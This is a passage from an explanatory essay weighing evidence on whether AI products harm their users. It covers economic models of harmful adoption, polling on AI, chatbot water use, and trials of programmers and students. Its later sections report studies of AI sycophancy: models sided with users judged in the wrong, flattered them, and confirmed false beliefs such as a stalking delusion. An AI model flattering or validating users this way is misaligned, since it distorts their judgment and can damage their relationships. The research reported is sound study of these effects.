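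The evidence for a trap is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. About 60% of TikTok users would have paid to have everyone quit, but only 46% of Instagram users would have, and the average for Instagram was only $6. However, when students were asked directly, 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 33% of TikTok users (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026, *Product market traps in social media*). Some students may have wanted a month's break from TikTok without wanting it gone for good.

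The participants may also differ from other users. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users whom the researchers approached agreed to join the part of the study that involved quitting, and those who refused may like the platforms more. Among the Instagram users who refused, a large minority (39%) still said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took part. Participants also thought the mass shutdown of Instagram had only about a 45% chance of happening. Their doubt probably didn't create the result, since those who thought the shutdown more likely were keener on it.

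In a podcast episode, *Is Social Media a Trap?*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss the study's puzzling difference in network effects between the two platforms. Instagram relies more on people's existing friends, so one would expect it to lose more of its value when fellow students leave, but the payment that users required fell by 29% for TikTok and by only 21% for Instagram.

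It is also unclear what would replace a platform that everyone left. In a later experiment, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (*Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, 2025) found that people valued other social apps much more if a ban removed everybody from TikTok than if they quit alone. Students who would pay to close TikTok may therefore be imagining their friends on Instagram rather than a campus without social media, and closing TikTok could make other apps harder to leave.

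Companies can profit from a trap by making life worse for people who don't use their product. Bursztyn and colleagues mention that iPhones show messages from Android phones in green bubbles, which may sell iPhones by embarrassing people who don't own one. They recommend limits on such design features, and also discuss taxes and restrictions on use.

The Stanford survey asked AI users only about giving up AI on their own, so it would have counted people as benefiting from AI even if they were trapped into using it because others did. A student who uses a chatbot only to keep up with classmates' polished essays would still want to be paid to stop. But the survey can't show how many users are in that position, and someone who asks a chatbot to explain a rash has no such reason to care whether others use one.

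### Models of harmful AI adoption

Several recent papers use mathematical models to examine whether AI could leave people worse off even if each user gains by adopting it. They describe externalities, usually damage to a shared store of knowledge or writing.

The model by Acemoglu and colleagues describes how AI advice can reduce what people learn. Someone choosing investments needs general knowledge, such as how bonds work, and specific knowledge about their own plans and appetite for risk. Studying provides both, and some of the general knowledge spreads to other people. An AI agent that recommends a portfolio leaves the person better off, but they study less and so add less to what everyone knows. Future investors then have less reason to study, because specific knowledge is less useful without general knowledge. If people cut their effort readily enough and the AI's advice is accurate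 enough, general knowledge eventually disappears.

In this model, some intermediate level of accuracy is best for society. According to the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, the model implies a temporary moratorium on AI agents, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. That is a drastic proposal to base on a model, and *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects to popular accounts that claim the result shows more accurate AI is always worse. Greater accuracy does harm only past a threshold, and only if the assumptions about effort and knowledge hold.

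Critics also dispute those assumptions. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that the people in the model belong to identical cohorts that never overlap, so there are no older people to pass on what they know. The main version of the model also leaves out knowledge that AI produces without human help. When Acemoglu and colleagues add some, general knowledge no longer disappears completely. Their argument would fail if AI could fully replace human discovery. They cite declines in activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Those declines show that people contribute less to two shared sources, but they don't show that society knows less overall.

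*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) models the harm done when AI systems train on their own output and get worse. People work in pairs, and each can do their share by hand, leave it to AI or do nothing. In one example, work done by hand takes 2 units of effort and is worth 2.25 to each partner, so if both work by hand, each ends up with 2.5 after subtracting their effort. AI work takes 1.5 units of effort and is just as good at first, so people switch to it. As they do, its quality falls, until half of them use AI and each piece of AI work is worth 1.75 to each partner. Nobody can then gain by switching either way, and people end up with 2.25 on average, down from 2.5.

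Baumann and colleagues prove that AI always lowers welfare in cases like this one, where people would have done the work anyway and AI gets much worse with use. In their model, AI raises welfare when it does work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as transcribing a meeting. The pessimistic result depends on AI never being better than human work and getting worse as more people use it. Chatbots have improved greatly since 2022 while their use has grown rapidly, so other progress has so far outweighed any such deterioration.

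Taitler and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI*, model an AI company that draws users away from a human forum. (In Braess's paradox, building a new road makes everyone's journey slower.) The AI is better than the forum just after training but goes out of date, while the forum becomes less useful as people leave it. The company chooses when to pay for retraining. In their numerical example, the most profitable schedule retrains the AI seven times in 20 rounds, and users are better off than with only the forum. But they show that in other cases the most profitable schedule leaves users worse off than if the AI had never existed. Users stay with an outdated AI because the forum has emptied. However, the model has only one AI company, and a competitor that retrained more often could win those users over.

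Cheap AI content can also do harm by crowding a market. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) models a market in which the total volume of AI-generated material harms every consumer, for instance by making good work harder to find. If this effect is strong enough, a fall in the cost of producing AI content makes society worse off even though prices fall, and the people who care most about quality may stop buying altogether.

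These models show that popular AI products could do more harm than good, but not how likely that is. Regulators need to know which mechanism is at work, because a remedy that works against one can be useless against another.

| Mechanism | What buyers would perceive | Would information cut demand? | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | The harm, but they give it too little weight | Only a little | A tax equal to the part they leave out |
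| Hidden costs | A low price, but not the later costs | Yes, though competitors may not supply it | Compulsory disclosure |
| Worthless treatments | Apparent successes | Yes, if they trust trials over anecdotes | Independent testing |
| Externalities | Little or no harm to themselves | Only among buyers who care about others | A tax, liability or a legal limit |
| Buyers who are not the users | Their own gain, but not the user's loss | Only if they care or the user can bargain | A say for users, or liability for buyers |
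| Collective traps | The harm, and the cost of quitting alone | Hardly at all | Quitting together, or limits on features that penalise non-users |

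## Whether the public exaggerates or overlooks the harms of AI

Some of the mechanisms above work only if buyers overlook a harm. Other writers think the public instead worries about AI harms that are small or don't exist. That would explain how opinion of AI can be so poor while its use keeps growing. People would be answering pollsters based on news about AI while continuing to use the chatbot they know.

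### The case that alarm runs ahead of harm

People can overestimate some dangers and underestimate others. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people in Oregon to estimate how many Americans die each year from various causes. One group, told that car accidents killed 50,000, typically guessed 688 deaths from tornadoes and 2,138 from diabetes. The true figures were about 90 and 38,950. News coverage was a plausible cause of such errors, because the local paper reported murders nearly ten times as often as suicides, which were more common.

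This theory predicts that people exaggerate the AI harms that make headlines, such as a suicide after months of talking to a chatbot, and overlook dull ones, such as a gradual loss of writing skill.

The evidence that media coverage makes people overestimate dramatic risks is weaker than the theory's fame suggests. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) compared the original American data from Lichtenstein and colleagues with two later studies from Germany and Switzerland. The media overreported dramatic deaths in all three countries, but the public's estimates had a matching bias only in the American data. People seemed to judge from deaths among those they knew rather than from the news. Even the Americans guessed only 8,441 murders when there were about 18,860. Lichtenstein and colleagues counted murder as overestimated because people underestimated most equally common causes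 of death by even more.

If people judge AI by their own circle too, they should notice a harm to a friend that clearly involves a chatbot. They would be slow to notice a diffuse harm, such as a friend's writing getting worse, because the friend might just be tired or busy.

A second argument is that some kinds of risk frighten people more than others. In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described two qualities that make a hazard seem worse. One is dread, which people feel towards hazards that are catastrophic, fatal and outside their control. The other is unfamiliarity, which is greatest when a hazard is new, invisible and slow to show its effects. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. AI is new, hard to understand and,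 according to some of the people who build it, potentially catastrophic, so one would expect people to fear it more than its record so far justifies.

But when researchers asked lay people to estimate annual deaths, they gave answers fairly close to the experts'. Slovic concluded that they rated nuclear power as risky because they also cared about rare disasters and future generations, which a count of past deaths leaves out. Someone who fears AI for similar reasons may not be mistaken about how chatbots affect their users today.

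A third argument is historical. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben describes a 1941 study in which the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half the children she examined were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Orben argues that such panics follow a cycle. Adults worry about a new technology, politicians ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start almost from scratch because they have no good theory from the last panic. By the time they know much, a newer technology has taken over and the cycle begins again.

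The history of technology panics is a good reason not to treat alarm as evidence of harm, but it gives little reason to think that a given technology is harmless. Orben's complaint is largely that research arrives too late to tell. The history also leaves out worries that turned out to be right, such as those about lead paint, because nobody counts them as panics.

### How much water a question uses

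The popular belief that AI uses a lot of water can be checked against measurements. In September 2024, the Washington Post, working with researchers at the University of California, Riverside, reported that writing a 100-word email with OpenAI's GPT-4 used 519 millilitres of water, a little more than a bottle. The comparison spread widely. In June 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put the average ChatGPT query at 0.000085 gallons, about a third of a millilitre. The Post's figure is about 1,600 times Altman's. Two months later, Google put the median text prompt to its Gemini chatbot at 0.26 millilitres.

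Shaolei Ren, one of the Riverside researchers, objected that Google had counted the water its data centres use for cooling but not the water that power stations use to generate their electricity. That is a fair criticism, and its effect is easy to estimate. Google's median prompt used 0.24 watt-hours, and American power stations consume about 3 litres of water per kilowatt-hour:

0.26 ml + (0.00024 kWh × 3,000 ml per kWh) ≈ 1 ml

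The correction roughly quadruples Google's figure, but the result is still only about 1/500 of a bottle. The French company Mistral, using a broader method, estimated 45 millilitres for a page of text from its own assistant, less than a tenth of a bottle. These figures are from 2025 and describe short text exchanges. An agent that works on a problem for hours would use far more. Altman did not explain how he got his figure. But people who believe that an ordinary question uses a bottle of water probably overestimate by a factor of hundreds.

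It is harder to say how many people believe this. In March 2026, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, and 64% of them gave water use as one reason, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those who cited water may have been thinking about the local supply rather than the water used by their own queries. A large data centre can strain a dry town's water supply even if each query uses only a few drops.

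### What people tell pollsters

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys that recruited Americans at random and found more negative than positive answers about AI in all of them. He left out polls of volunteers who sign up online, because these can be badly biased.

The wording of a poll affects the size of the majority that views AI negatively. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, lets people say that they are equally concerned and excited about AI in daily life. In June 2026, 37% chose that answer, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). In October, a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked people to choose whether AI was good or bad for society, and 57% said bad and 42%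 said good (ABC News, 2026, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). The same people split 50% to 49% on whether it was good or bad for them personally.

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many other countries, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). In Pew's 2025 international report, half of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with a median of 34% across all 25 countries and 16% in South Korea. South Koreans can use much the same chatbots as Americans, so differences in the products can't explain much of that gap. Expectations about jobs, trust in government and what people hear about AI seem more likely causes.

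Meanwhile, use has grown quickly. In February 2026, 49% of American adults said they used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, although Pew changed the question slightly in between (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Other surveys give higher figures. Elon University found in May that 65% had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025 (Rainie and Anderson, 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*). Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that 72% had used at least one major AI tool at some point.

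### The risks that worry people most

If public opinion followed harm, people would worry most about the risks with the best evidence behind them. The October poll asked about five risks. The share of Americans who called each a high risk was:

- 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems
- 65% for the loss of many jobs
- 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI
- 54% for greater economic inequality
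- 33% for human extinction

The top of this list is reasonable. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Job losses are harder to judge because the public is mostly making a forecast. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, and economists disagree. Extinction is the most dramatic of the five risks, yet the fewest people rated it high, which suggests that drama alone does not drive concern.

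A separate poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The two results are compatible, because people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely.

The list is even less useful for judging whether people notice harm to users, because only one of its five risks, losing the ability to make one's own decisions, mainly harms the user. It leaves out dangerous advice, flattery, emotional dependence and worsening mental illness, so the answers can't show whether people overlook or exaggerate these harms.

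Most people know that chatbots make mistakes. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 76% said they could trust AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever. One in five had nevertheless used AI for medical advice. Of the users in the Elon survey, 66% said they checked answers against other sources, and 22% said they had felt manipulated. These results don't suggest that the public trusts chatbots blindly, though people may check answers less often than they say.

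Some people may also be too cautious about AI in health care. Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Most (81%) wanted both to read their scans, but 14% still wanted only the human, even though this meant a less accurate reading. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that in June, 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment. Their doubts are easier to defend, because they had not been told that the tools would be more accurate than a doctor.

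### Users and non-users

If people feared AI because it was unfamiliar, those who use it most should worry least. The best test would compare users with non-users, but most published figures compare groups that differ in how much they use AI, and the results conflict.

Asian Americans fit the theory. Seven in ten use chatbots, and about twice as many expect AI to affect them positively as negatively (41% to 20%). This pattern held after Pew Research Center accounted for age, gender, income and education. Adults under 30 don't fit the theory. Most use chatbots, yet 48% expect AI to harm society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. They are also the only age group in which about as many people say chatbots hurt their creativity as say chatbots help it.

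Knowledge of AI has a mixed effect too. It seems to make people surer of AI's benefits but no less worried about its dangers. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 54% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 61% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But half of the first group were very concerned about AI, compared with 31% of the second.

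The differences by income are larger. In households earning under $50,000, 60% expected AI to do more harm than good, and 11% of workers used it in their jobs. In households earning over $200,000, 41% expected more harm than good, and 62% of workers used it. The richer group may be less worried because they are more familiar with AI, or because they have more to gain from it.

Even a direct comparison of users with non-users would be hard to interpret, because people who dislike AI are less likely to start using it. Pew found that lack of interest was the most common major reason for not using chatbots, given by 60% of non-users, ahead of worries about privacy and accuracy.

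### What moved opinion

Concern rose most sharply just after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Few studies of chatbots' effects on users existed in 2023, though far more have come out since. People were therefore reacting to a powerful new product, and to what they heard about it, before there was much evidence that it harmed users. Their reaction may still have been sensible, since people can see that a machine writes well and worry about their jobs without needing a study.

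Overall concern about AI has been flat since 2023, but it has fallen from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64 and risen from 42% to 55% among adults under 30. Worry about jobs is a likely reason for the rise, as the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs grew from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Growing familiarity could explain the fall among the older group, but chatbot use has risen in every age group, so familiarity should have reduced concern among younger adults too.

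Politics has probably moved opinion too. Republicans were about 15 percentage points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI in 2021 and 2023, but the parties were level by 2025, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2026, more Democrats than Republicans were mainly concerned (56% to 49%). Donald Trump, who has called warnings about AI a hoax, had returned to the presidency in January 2025. The harms of chatbots did not shift from Republicans to Democrats over those years, so they don't explain the reversal. Democrats' greater concern doesn't come from avoiding AI either, since employed Democrats were more likely than employed Republicans to use it in their work (41% to 33%).

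Dramatic news doesn't always move opinion. Quinnipiac found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11% over the same period, so people making up their minds may account for much of the increase. By September, after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, 53% expected more harm than good.

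Polls differ on how much public opinion of AI changed over the past year. Bentley University and Gallup found that nearly four in ten Americans now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, as Semafor reported. Pew's measure rose by only two points in about the same period. Both results could be right because the questions differ, and someone can go from mildly to firmly negative about AI without changing their answer to Pew.

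These trends suggest that people's views of AI depend more on how they expect it to affect jobs, and on their politics, than on evidence about how chatbots affect their users. A poor public rating of AI is therefore weak evidence that the products harm their users, and opinion could stay poor even if the products became much safer.

### Bad for society, better for oneself

People are consistently gloomier about AI's effect on others than about its effect on themselves.

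| Poll | Society or other people | Oneself |
|---|---|---|
| ABC News, October 2026 | 57% say AI is bad for society | 49% say AI is bad for them |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 40% expect a negative effect on society | 31% expect a negative effect on themselves |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 70% expect fewer jobs | 30% of workers fear that their own job may become obsolete |
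| Rainie and Anderson, May 2026 | 55% are not confident that others will keep their ability to think critically | 8% of users say AI has worsened their own critical thinking |

People can be satisfied with the AI they use and still be right that AI is making the country worse. If AI eliminated one job in ten, it would be a disaster for the labour market, yet nine workers in ten would keep their jobs. AI can also harm people who don't use it, as when someone makes a convincing fake video for fun and it fools others. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 28% of Americans said they had shared a video that they later found out was AI-generated.

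The other explanation is that people think they are less at risk than others, which psychologists call unrealistic optimism. In a 1980 study, Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing various events with their classmates' chances. On average, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones, which can't be true of the whole group. Many smokers judge their own risk in a similar way.

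The figures on critical thinking look most like users exempting themselves from a harm they expect for others. Among users in the Elon survey, 42% said AI had improved their own critical thinking, about five times as many as said it had worsened it. But the question about other people was about AI's future effect on everyone, while the question about users was about the present. A person could think that AI has helped them so far and will eventually harm most people, including themselves. Among users, 39% also admitted they were becoming too dependent on AI for answers, and 51% said they felt lazy at least some of the time when using it. Polls can't show whether users judge their own skills accurately, so that has to be tested with experiments.

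Polling on jobs is weaker evidence than it seems that people think they will escape harms they expect for others. In a Quinnipiac poll, 81% of Americans born between 1997 and 2008 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 26% of those who were employed worried about their own. Quinnipiac asked the second question only of people who had a job, so the 26% figure can't reflect the worries of graduates who can't find a first job because firms have automated entry-level work.

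The share of Americans who say AI is bad for them personally also matters more than the gap between that share and the figure for society. That share is 49%. If the Elon figure of 65% for weekly use is right, at least 14% of adults both use AI weekly and say it is bad for them, since the two shares add up to 114%. If Pew's estimate of use, also 49%, is closer to the truth, there may be no overlap. People who say AI is bad for them don't necessarily mean that a chatbot harms them. Someone who has never used one may be thinking of a higher electricity bill, a scam call or an employer's plans.

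### What would settle the question

Lichtenstein and colleagues could compare beliefs with facts because they had death statistics. The closest equivalent for AI would be to ask people how many users per thousand suffer a particular harm in a year and compare their answers with a measured rate. Asking people how worried they are can't show whether they exaggerate the harm. For a diffuse harm, the measured rate would have to come from a randomized trial, because a count of cases can't show how many a chatbot caused.

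To find out whether users exempt themselves from the harms of AI, researchers would need to ask people the same question about themselves and about a typical user, then test their skills or health over the following year. If most people thought they were doing better than the typical user but the tests showed otherwise, self-exemption would explain their answers. If users turned out to be fine while other people were harmed, both of their answers would have been right.

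The effect of familiarity would be easier to measure. Researchers could give free access and some training to a random half of a group of non-users, then ask both halves about AI six months later. Frequent polls with fixed wording would help to separate the effect of news from the effect of evidence, especially if they covered advice, flattery and dependence as well as jobs and extinction. If concern rose after a heavily reported lawsuit but not after a large study of the same harm, that would suggest people were following the news.

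## Whether users notice when an AI product harms them

Few studies measure both how an AI product affects its users and how they think it affects them. This is easiest to do at work and at school, where researchers can time tasks and compare exam scores. Effects on quarrels and friendships worry critics more but are much harder to measure.

### Work and school

In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers believed afterwards that AI had cut the time they took by 20%.

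People can easily overestimate how much time AI saves them, because they don't do the same task both with and without it. A programmer who fixes a bug in two hours with AI has to guess how long it would have taken without it, and may guess too high if the work felt easy. Most people who use AI at work have to make the same kind of guess, with no trial to correct it.

The programmers did lose time, but the slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%, and someone might reasonably accept a slower day if it is less tiring. METR was also paying them $150 an hour, so a slow task cost them no money.

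The result doesn't describe newer tools either. METR (2026) concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up by February 2026. In a second trial, begun in August 2025, ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, and METR considers them unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. If AI halved the time for big jobs but didn't speed up small ones, a trial in which programmers submitted only small ones would show no speedup.

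When programmers turn down paid work rather than give up AI, their choice is good evidence that they value it but weaker evidence that it makes them faster, since programmers in the first trial were also sure that AI helped. Even if programmers were wrong about AI in early 2025 and right a year later, they may not have become any better at judging whether it helps them.

Students can similarly misjudge how much they have learned. In a 2023 trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues let some practise maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest with only their notes and textbooks. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but on an exam without AI, its users scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI. They didn't think they had learned any less. The version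 that gave hints raised practice scores by 127%, but its users scored about the same on the exam as students who had practised without AI, although they thought they had done better.

Exam marks measure this harm independently of anyone's opinion of the chatbot. However, the trial covered only four sessions, used a 2023 model that often got the maths wrong, and found that hints removed most of the harm. Students can evidently fail to notice that a chatbot has made them learn less, but a trial this short is weak evidence of how often that happens.

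### Flattery

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel never gets a test result showing whether its advice was good. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first checked how often 11 AI models took the user's side. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do about 50% more often than people did. Readers of a Reddit forum had voted that the writers of 2,000 posts were in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of those posts. In an example from Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), a user had pretended to their girlfriend to be unemployed. The model called this unconventional but credited the user with a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

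The team then tested how flattering answers affect people, in two experiments with 1,604 participants. The version that *Science* published in March 2026 added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either took their side or didn't. Those who talked to the flattering AI rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise mend the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher and said they were more likely to use it again.

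Participants don't seem to have noticed the flattery. They rated the flattering and non-flattering AI models as equally objective, perhaps because the flattering ones rarely said outright that users were right and instead defended them in neutral, academic language. Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher, thinks people know that chatbots flatter them but don't know that the flattery makes them more self-centred.

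Distrusting AI did little to protect people from its flattery. In the added experiment, 801 people read advice written by AI, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written it. Those who believed the advice came from AI trusted it less and rated it lower, yet flattery swayed them just as much. Flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective.

Cheng and colleagues found that participants' attitudes changed, but did not show that this led to harm. They measured willingness to apologise straight after the conversation, but not whether anyone later apologised or lost a friend. In the experiment with real conflicts, they also couldn't know who had been at fault, so some participants may have been correct to think they were in the right. The other two experiments used invented versions of disputes in which Reddit readers had blamed the writer, and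 the effects were larger.

A more serious problem is that the flattering AI was compared with one that disapproved of what the participant had done, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more contrite rather than from flattery making them more stubborn. The researchers found it hard to include a neutral AI because participants often took neutral answers as approval.

Another objection is that friends flatter people too. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes a letter to *Science* in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University argued that strangers' votes online may not reflect how people talk to each other in real life. Cheng and colleagues replied that they had chosen people with no stake in the quarrel, and that nobody yet knows whether close friends would agree with the user more or less than strangers do. If a user would otherwise have asked a loyal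 friend, the chatbot's flattery may have changed little.

### Choosing the flatterer

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) managed to compare a flattering AI with a neutral one by using a second AI to remove any approval from the neutral answers. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering AI didn't make them blame the other person in a conflict more or consider that person's point of view less. These outcomes differ a little from those that Cheng and colleagues measured, but the findings suggest that criticism caused part of the earlier result.

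In another experiment, 500 people discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled AIs: one that flattered them, one that was neutral and one that challenged them. They then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to, and 54.6% picked the flattering AI. About a third would have picked it if people had no preference.

The reasons people gave for picking the comforting AI suggest that they partly understood what they were choosing. They were more likely than the others to say that their AI had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Someone who wants comfort after a bad day isn't making a mistake by picking the comforting chatbot.

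*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed the instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries would give an AI about how to behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49%. These people were describing an ideal AI in the abstract. Some people who ask for truth may still choose flattery when the subject is their own behaviour, although nobody compared the two preferences in the same people.

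Participants in the choice experiment couldn't know how the flattering AI would affect them over time. To study the long-term effects, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks, on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could be harmful. The flattering AI's users found their conversations more helpful and felt better after them. But they rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral AI.

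The likely reason is that other people compared badly with the AI. Users felt more understood by people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points with the neutral AI but only 0.13 with the flattering one. Users of the flattering AI might notice that they enjoyed time with friends slightly less without suspecting the chatbot. If so, the harm would make the chatbot look better by comparison.

The drop in satisfaction is some evidence of harm, but it is small and comes from one of the trial's exploratory measures. Users of the flattering AI spent as much time with other people as users of the neutral AI did, and the three AIs had similar effects on mood. Three weeks is too short to tell whether the difference would grow or fade.

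### Wanting more and liking less

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking something and wanting it. A gambler may enjoy slot machines less each month and still feel a stronger urge to play. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same happens with AI companions.

Researchers multiplied a fixed pattern of numbers by a setting from −1 to +1 and added the result to the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an open model. Higher settings made the model act warm, humorous and eager to build a relationship, while lower settings made it act cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of five settings and had them talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

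Kirk and colleagues found that after the first conversation, people rated warm models 11 points more engaging than cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm models and come to like the cold ones more. But users of the warm models were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and at the end of the month they were about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. Across all the models, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one, one more person fell into this group.

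Over the month, the warm models had no measurable benefit for participants' emotional or social health compared with the cold ones. Participants seem to have judged this fairly well, since they rated the warm models no more helpful throughout. That they still wanted more of the warm models looks more like habit than ignorance of a hidden downside.

Kirk and colleagues did not find that the warm models harmed people, and wanting more contact isn't a harm in itself. Participants' sadness rose mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access, and people are also sad when a good holiday ends. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but no worse than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the conversations took up time participants could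 have spent on something better.

Advice can also satisfy people without improving their lives. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who discussed a personal matter such as their health with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% said they had followed its advice. Most of them presumably expected the advice to help, but their well-being did not improve.

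Users who say that an AI companion cheers them up are often right, at least for that evening. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to one eased loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another experiment, texting a randomly assigned person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person. Someone who spends every evening with a chatbot can't compare the effect with that of texting a person instead.

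The evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of 1,182 Character.AI users and a second survey about a year later. Users who continued to use chatbots for companionship tended to have lower well-being, apparently because they had less contact with other people. But only 439 people answered the second survey, and some may have turned to chatbots because their social lives were already getting worse. About a quarter of those who answered (108) had stopped using chatbots. Some may have quit because they noticed a harm, and others because they got bored.

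### Approval and regret in real conversations

In most of these experiments, researchers asked people to have conversations they might never have started themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million real Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's belief that relatives and intelligence services were stalking them.

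Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rate of moderate and severe cases combined was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% in those about software.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with a moderate or severe risk had a higher approval rate than average. Approval was also above average when the user had apparently come to believe something false. But it was far below average when the user had acted on Claude's words in a way that seemed to go against their own values. For instance, some people sent an ex-partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to complain that "it wasn't me".

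So people seem to notice a harm when they experience its consequences, as when an ex-partner blocks them. They don't notice a false belief, because anyone who holds one thinks it is true. But part of this contrast comes from how the researchers identified the cases. They recognised harmful actions partly by the user's expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. They recognised false beliefs partly by statements such as thanks to Claude for opening the user's eyes, and grateful people give high ratings.

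The classifier may also have made too many mistakes to count such rare events reliably. A reader of *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a summary of the research, suggested that the false alarm rate could exceed one in a thousand. At that rate, 1.5 million harmless conversations would produce 1,500 false alarms, more than the roughly 1,140 conversations that Claude flagged as carrying a severe risk of distorted beliefs. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but that would include a "severe" rating where a person had said "moderate".

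The count of people who were actually misled probably also misses some, because someone who regrets a message a week later may never return to tell the chatbot. The researchers therefore consider the count a lower bound.

The high approval rates don't prove that users liked being misled, because nobody knows how they would have rated a franker answer. Cheng's experiments are better evidence, because participants were assigned an AI at random and still preferred the flattering one.

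### How ratings carry the error into the product

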